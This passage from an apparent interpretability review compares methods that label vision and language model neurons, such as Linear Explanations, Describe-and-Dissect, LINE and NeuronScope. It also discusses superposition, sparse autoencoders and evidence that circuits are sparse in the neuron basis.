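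| Method | ResNet-50, raters alone | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT, raters alone | ViT, with SigLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LE(SigLIP), one concept | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.124 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| DnD | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

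DnD, the clear favourite in the original study, now has the lowest average. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons. DnD and MAIA use only high activations, which can make their descriptions too specific to fit lower activations. The quality of their descriptions also varies more, and a few excellent ones don't make up for the poor ones.

The result is good evidence that DnD's original lead depended on the type of test, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the methods. The same lab developed LE, CLIP-Dissect and DnD. LE gets its concepts from SigLIP and selects them by correlation, which is also the measure in this test. The weighting should prevent the choice of images from favouring LE, but half of the scores also use SigLIP's estimates directly. In the scores based on raters alone, DnD comes second on ResNet-50, 0.02 behind LE, and each of the two scores has a standard error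 of just over 0.01.

The researchers also replaced GPT-3.5 in DnD with the smaller, open Llama 3.1. They argue that this did no harm because Llama 2 had already done better than GPT-3.5, but that finding comes from the test on 26 neurons. DnD's average is low mostly because it scored poorly on the vision transformer, possibly due to a problem in its code.

### Revising a description in a loop

While working on a newer method, *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) found the problem with DnD's code, a bug in how it crops images for vision transformers. LINE, released in April 2026, keeps revising its candidates instead of writing them once. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Llama 3.1 uses the scores to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five images of it, and the neuron's average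 activation on those images becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt to summarise the best three concepts, the highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

For one neuron, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which had the highest score at 1.46. New concepts like this scored highest for 25% of neurons on average.

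Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with DnD but not with LE. On the CoSy benchmark, they measured how often a generated image of the label activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does. LINE averaged 0.95, CLIP-Dissect 0.84, INVERT 0.82 and DnD 0.76. This test closely resembles the way LINE chooses its labels, and it is one of the measures that favour overly specific descriptions.

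They therefore also measured correlation, with SigLIP as the simulator. LINE averaged 0.047, DnD 0.041, and CLIP-Dissect and INVERT 0.024 each. DnD beats CLIP-Dissect here, whereas the lab's retest found the opposite, and it also beats LINE on the two networks trained to recognise places. All the values are surprisingly low. DnD scored 0.066 on a layer of ResNet-50, but the lab's own SigLIP simulation gave it 0.153 on the same layer, so the two set-ups must differ and their numbers are not comparable.

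The loop adds little to the correlation, which was 0.045 for the best label on the starting scoreboard and 0.047 for the full method. LINE is also much slower than DnD. It takes 381 to 534 seconds per neuron, mostly to generate images.

### How far a description depends on the probing images

A different set of probing images might have produced a different label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use statistical learning theory to limit this risk. Similar mathematics applies to describing a neuron and training a network, because both involve finding a match between a network and labels, with the labels given in training and part of the network given when describing a neuron.

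Suppose a method picks the concept with the highest similarity to the neuron from a list of |C| concepts, using n randomly drawn images. If the measure of similarity is accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen concept's true similarity is within 2r of the best on the list, where

r = √[ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n]

With 20,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, 2r is about 0.023 for accuracy. For IoU, n counts only the images that activate the neuron or show the concept. With 500 such images, 2r is about 0.23, which is too large to separate most candidates. Accuracy has the tighter guarantee, but it fails both sanity checks, and for a rare concept almost any description scores within 0.023 of the best.

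To measure stability, Yan and colleagues draw 100 new datasets from the original probing images, allowing repeated images, and describe the neuron with each. They report the smallest set of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which sometimes produced abstract words such as "fostering".

They also prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a fixed margin, but a near-synonym could easily score within that margin. It also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, although they all reuse the same images and could repeat the same mistake.

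The main experiments don't include LE or DnD, and the theory doesn't fit either method exactly because it requires a finite list of concepts, while LE's weights can take any value and DnD generates its own phrases. Anyone could still repeat DnD on resampled images, but they would have to decide when two differently worded labels mean the same thing. At 38.8 seconds per run, 100 runs would take over an hour for a single neuron.

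## Deciding whether the neuron is the right thing to explain

Linear Explanations and Describe-and-Dissect both start from a single neuron and look for words that describe it. If a network does not store its concepts one per neuron, even a perfect method will give many neurons long or vague descriptions. Superposition is the main reason to suspect that networks do not store concepts one per neuron.

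### Two or three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a layer's activations as a sum of features. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, though they do not settle on one definition. Each feature i has a strength x_i and a direction W_i, which is a list with one number per neuron. The layer's activations are then

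h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_nW_n

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so when one feature is present, others seem to be slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and measure how far feature i shares its direction with the others by

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The result is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others.

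Researchers observe polysemanticity in a neuron, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. Two invented cases, each with two neurons, illustrate the difference.

In the first case, feature 1 has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 has (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 outputs 0.71 when either feature is present at strength 1, so it is polysemantic. But this is not superposition, because the directions are perpendicular (their overlap is 0) and there are only as many features as neurons. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees would give each feature its own unit.

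The second case has three features, with directions (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). Each pair has an inner product of about −0.5, so each feature's overlap, the sum of its squared inner products with the other two, is about 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This is superposition, and no rotation can give each of the three features its own neuron, because there are only two.

A network can still recover the features by taking the inner product of the activations with each direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only feature 1 is present, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0, 1) and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are recovered at half strength. This works well only if the features rarely occur together.

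Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this task, with 20 artificial features and five dimensions to store them in. When every feature was always present, the networks stored only the five most important. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more than five, at first by pointing pairs in opposite directions. Networks without the final step of replacing negative values with zero never stored more than five. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

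LE would not distinguish the two cases. Suppose it records activations after the network has set negative values to zero, as in ResNet-50, and only one feature is present at a time. In the second case, neuron 2 outputs 0.5 for feature 1, 0.5 for feature 2 and 0 for feature 3. If LE has a concept for each feature, it would describe this neuron as 0.5 × feature 1 + 0.5 × feature 2, and neuron 1 from the first case as 0.71 × feature 1 + 0.71 × feature 2. The formulas have the same form, and feature 3 appears in neither. LE can therefore show that a neuron is polysemantic but can't establish superposition.

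Running LE on the whole layer would help only a little. A concept's weights across all the neurons' formulas give an estimate of its direction. But the number of concepts may not match the number of features, since "lobster", "crustacean" and "seafood" may all name one feature. The greedy search also drops concepts that add little to the correlation, so it would discard many of the weak overlaps expected under superposition.

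A neuron can also look polysemantic because people don't recognise what it detects. In his February 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described neurons that he and his colleagues did not understand at first. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object. Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron in a vision transformer that responds to military ships, military aircraft and bald eagles. It may have several meanings, or a single one connected with the United States.

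### Whether the neurons are to blame for low scores

Both the LE and DnD papers say that some neurons may be impossible to describe simply, though neither discusses superposition by name. Oikarinen and Weng list three possible causes of LE's low simulation scores: the neurons are not interpretable, the explanations are not good enough, or the simulator is not good enough. They expect better explanations and simulators to bring significant gains, but believe much of the difficulty comes from neurons that have no simple explanation.

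Their experiments give some support to all three. Using CLIP instead of SigLIP to write the formulas lowered the average correlation in layer 4 of ResNet-50 from 0.377 to 0.324, and using CLIP as the simulator also lowered it, so better models might raise it further. But some neurons in a vision transformer scored above 0.9 with the standard models. The method can therefore describe a neuron accurately when the neuron is simple enough and the concept is on the list. This makes it more likely that the neurons themselves cause many of the low scores elsewhere.

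A low score is still poor evidence of superposition. LE's scores in ResNet-50 are lowest in the early layers, yet Olah considers the early layers of vision models the best example of layers with very little superposition. The scores there could be low because LE ignores position.

Bai and colleagues list polysemantic neurons as a limitation of DnD and of the earlier methods. They note that one generated phrase can mention several concepts, and they tried giving a neuron several labels. To do this, they kept the highest-scoring candidates and dropped any whose CLIP similarity to an already chosen label was too high. For one neuron in layer 2 of ResNet-50, the labels covered polka dots, metal textures and the colours black and white.

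These labels may describe different aspects of the same images instead of unrelated meanings. Since each candidate label has to cover most of the captions, a meaning found in only two or three images may never become a candidate. Extra labels also can't recover a role that appears only at lower activations, such as neuron 136's response to dogs.

### Splitting a neuron's behaviour into modes

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a newer method for language models, looks for a neuron's separate meanings from the start. It collects the passages that activate the neuron most and has a language model write a broad explanation that keeps every plausible pattern. It then splits the explanation into single conditions and groups similar ones into "modes". For each mode, a language model repeatedly rewrites the description, using the score of each earlier version as feedback. The scores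 mostly stop improving after about five rounds.

Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 modes, depending on the layer, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 in the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the average score in every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama and from 0.517 to 0.619 in layer 18 of Gemma.

These scores are not comparable with LE's. Liu and colleagues define the target for each description as the text in its own mode, whereas LE predicts a neuron's activation on every test image with one formula. Their main baseline is the same system without rewriting. Both versions use the same modes, so the comparison measures the effect of rewriting but not of splitting. The number of modes also depends on how the system groups the conditions. Because the system starts from high activations, it could miss a role that appears only at lower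 ones. Like LE, NeuronScope can show that a neuron responds to several things, but not whether the layer holds more features than neurons.

### Why some units are easier to describe

Whether a single unit should mean anything depends partly on the network's design. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them in a series of blocks. Each block adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Each block also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons are much like those in other networks.

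If every number in the residual stream were replaced with a mixture of all of them, and the next weights were adjusted to undo the mixing, the network would give exactly the same answers, but each number would mean something different. So there is no particular reason for one of those numbers to match a concept. The same mixing would not work for MLP neurons, because the network applies an activation function to each neuron separately, for example by setting negative values to zero. Mixing the neurons before that step would change the result.

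Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning the network's design makes the directions of individual neurons special. This may encourage features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Both neurons in the invented cases could belong to such a layer.

Oikarinen and Weng compared MLP neurons with single dimensions of the residual stream in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. These are the average correlation scores:

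| Part of ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | LE(Label) | LE(SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last block, MLP neurons | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| Last block, residual stream | 0.033 | 0.081 | 0.146 |
| One block earlier, MLP neurons | 0.107 | 0.194 | 0.309 |
| One block earlier, residual stream | 0.086 | 0.129 | 0.264 |

MLP neurons score higher in every comparison, as the theory predicts. The gap for LE(SigLIP) is 0.203 in the last block but only 0.045 one block earlier. The residual stream mostly lacks a privileged basis in both blocks, so something else must contribute to the larger gap. The measurements also differed, using only the position that feeds the classifier in the last block and averaging over all positions in the earlier one.

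MLP neurons also vary widely around their average. Some scored above 0.9, while about 5% never activated noticeably on any probing image. LE(SigLIP) used 1.8 concepts per neuron in the last block, compared with 4.7 in ResNet-50. Oikarinen and Weng think this is because the transformer's neurons tend to be either quite monosemantic or very hard to interpret, and LE gives short formulas for both.

### Learning new units instead

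Oikarinen and Weng and Bai and colleagues both call sparse autoencoders promising. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations h and computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, from which it tries to reconstruct the activations:

f = g(W_enc (h − b₁) + b₂)

ĥ = W_dec f + b₁

Here g is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to bring ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the autoencoder can have more features than the layer has neurons.

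LE starts from named concepts and fits one neuron at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns both the features and their directions from the whole layer. The autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is missing from LE's list of concepts, but someone then has to work out what the feature means.

LE and DnD could help with that, because a learned feature, like a neuron, gives a number for each image. Oikarinen and Weng say that LE would work on such features without modification. The researchers who ran the crowd-sourced retest expect methods based on language models to do better on sparse-autoencoder features than on neurons.

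The strongest reason for replacing neurons is safety. Olah would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation, which would require knowing every feature that could take part in it. In superposition, a rarely active feature could be a direction that matches no neuron, so someone who had read an accurate description of every neuron might still miss it. He said that much of the field's success would "rise and fall" on solving this problem.

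His argument applies more strongly to language models than to the image networks the lab built LE and DnD for. Superposition should be most common when features are rare and many of them are useful. Vertical edges appear in almost every photograph, while a particular person's name may appear once in many millions of words. He also reported seeing much more superposition in transformers than in vision models.

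Sparse autoencoders do not remove every effect of superposition. Overlapping features can still produce interference weights, which connect the features but have no real function. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these weights a central issue for explaining a model's general behaviour and not just its answer to one input.

Another option is to train networks whose neurons are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. The parts of the model that performed a given task often contained neurons matching natural concepts. This approach requires training a new model, so it does not explain an existing one.

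### The recent case for neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford, 2026) argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. It lists several problems with sparse autoencoders. Their reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the model's behaviour ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. One concept may split into several narrower features, or a specific feature may take over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Following a model through training also takes extra computing, because the features have to be updated as the model changes.

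They then tested whether neurons really are worse for tracing a model's behaviour. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each type of sentence, they ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated contribution to that preference, kept the top ones as a "circuit", and fixed all the others at their average activations. They scored the circuit by

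faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb. M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit active, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. A circuit that preserves the whole preference scores 1.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and holding those neurons fixed instead removed nearly all the preference. The circuits were about as small as circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because researchers measured the MLP's outputs, after the network had mixed its neurons. Measuring the neurons before the mixing, where they have a privileged basis, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap.

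Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. But changing the group for the general idea of a state did not alter the top answer.

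This is good evidence that individual neurons can be useful units for explaining a particular behaviour, but it does not rule out superposition. The agreement test uses a few sentence patterns in which little changes except the nouns and verbs. A neuron with five meanings could contribute to the circuit through one of them while the other four stay inactive. The circuits are small because few neurons matter for the task, and each of those neurons could still have several meanings.

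The approach also depends on descriptions of the kind LE and DnD try to provide. Arora and colleagues used automatically generated descriptions to help choose and group the 23 neurons. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that progress will need better descriptions and a principled way to group neurons.
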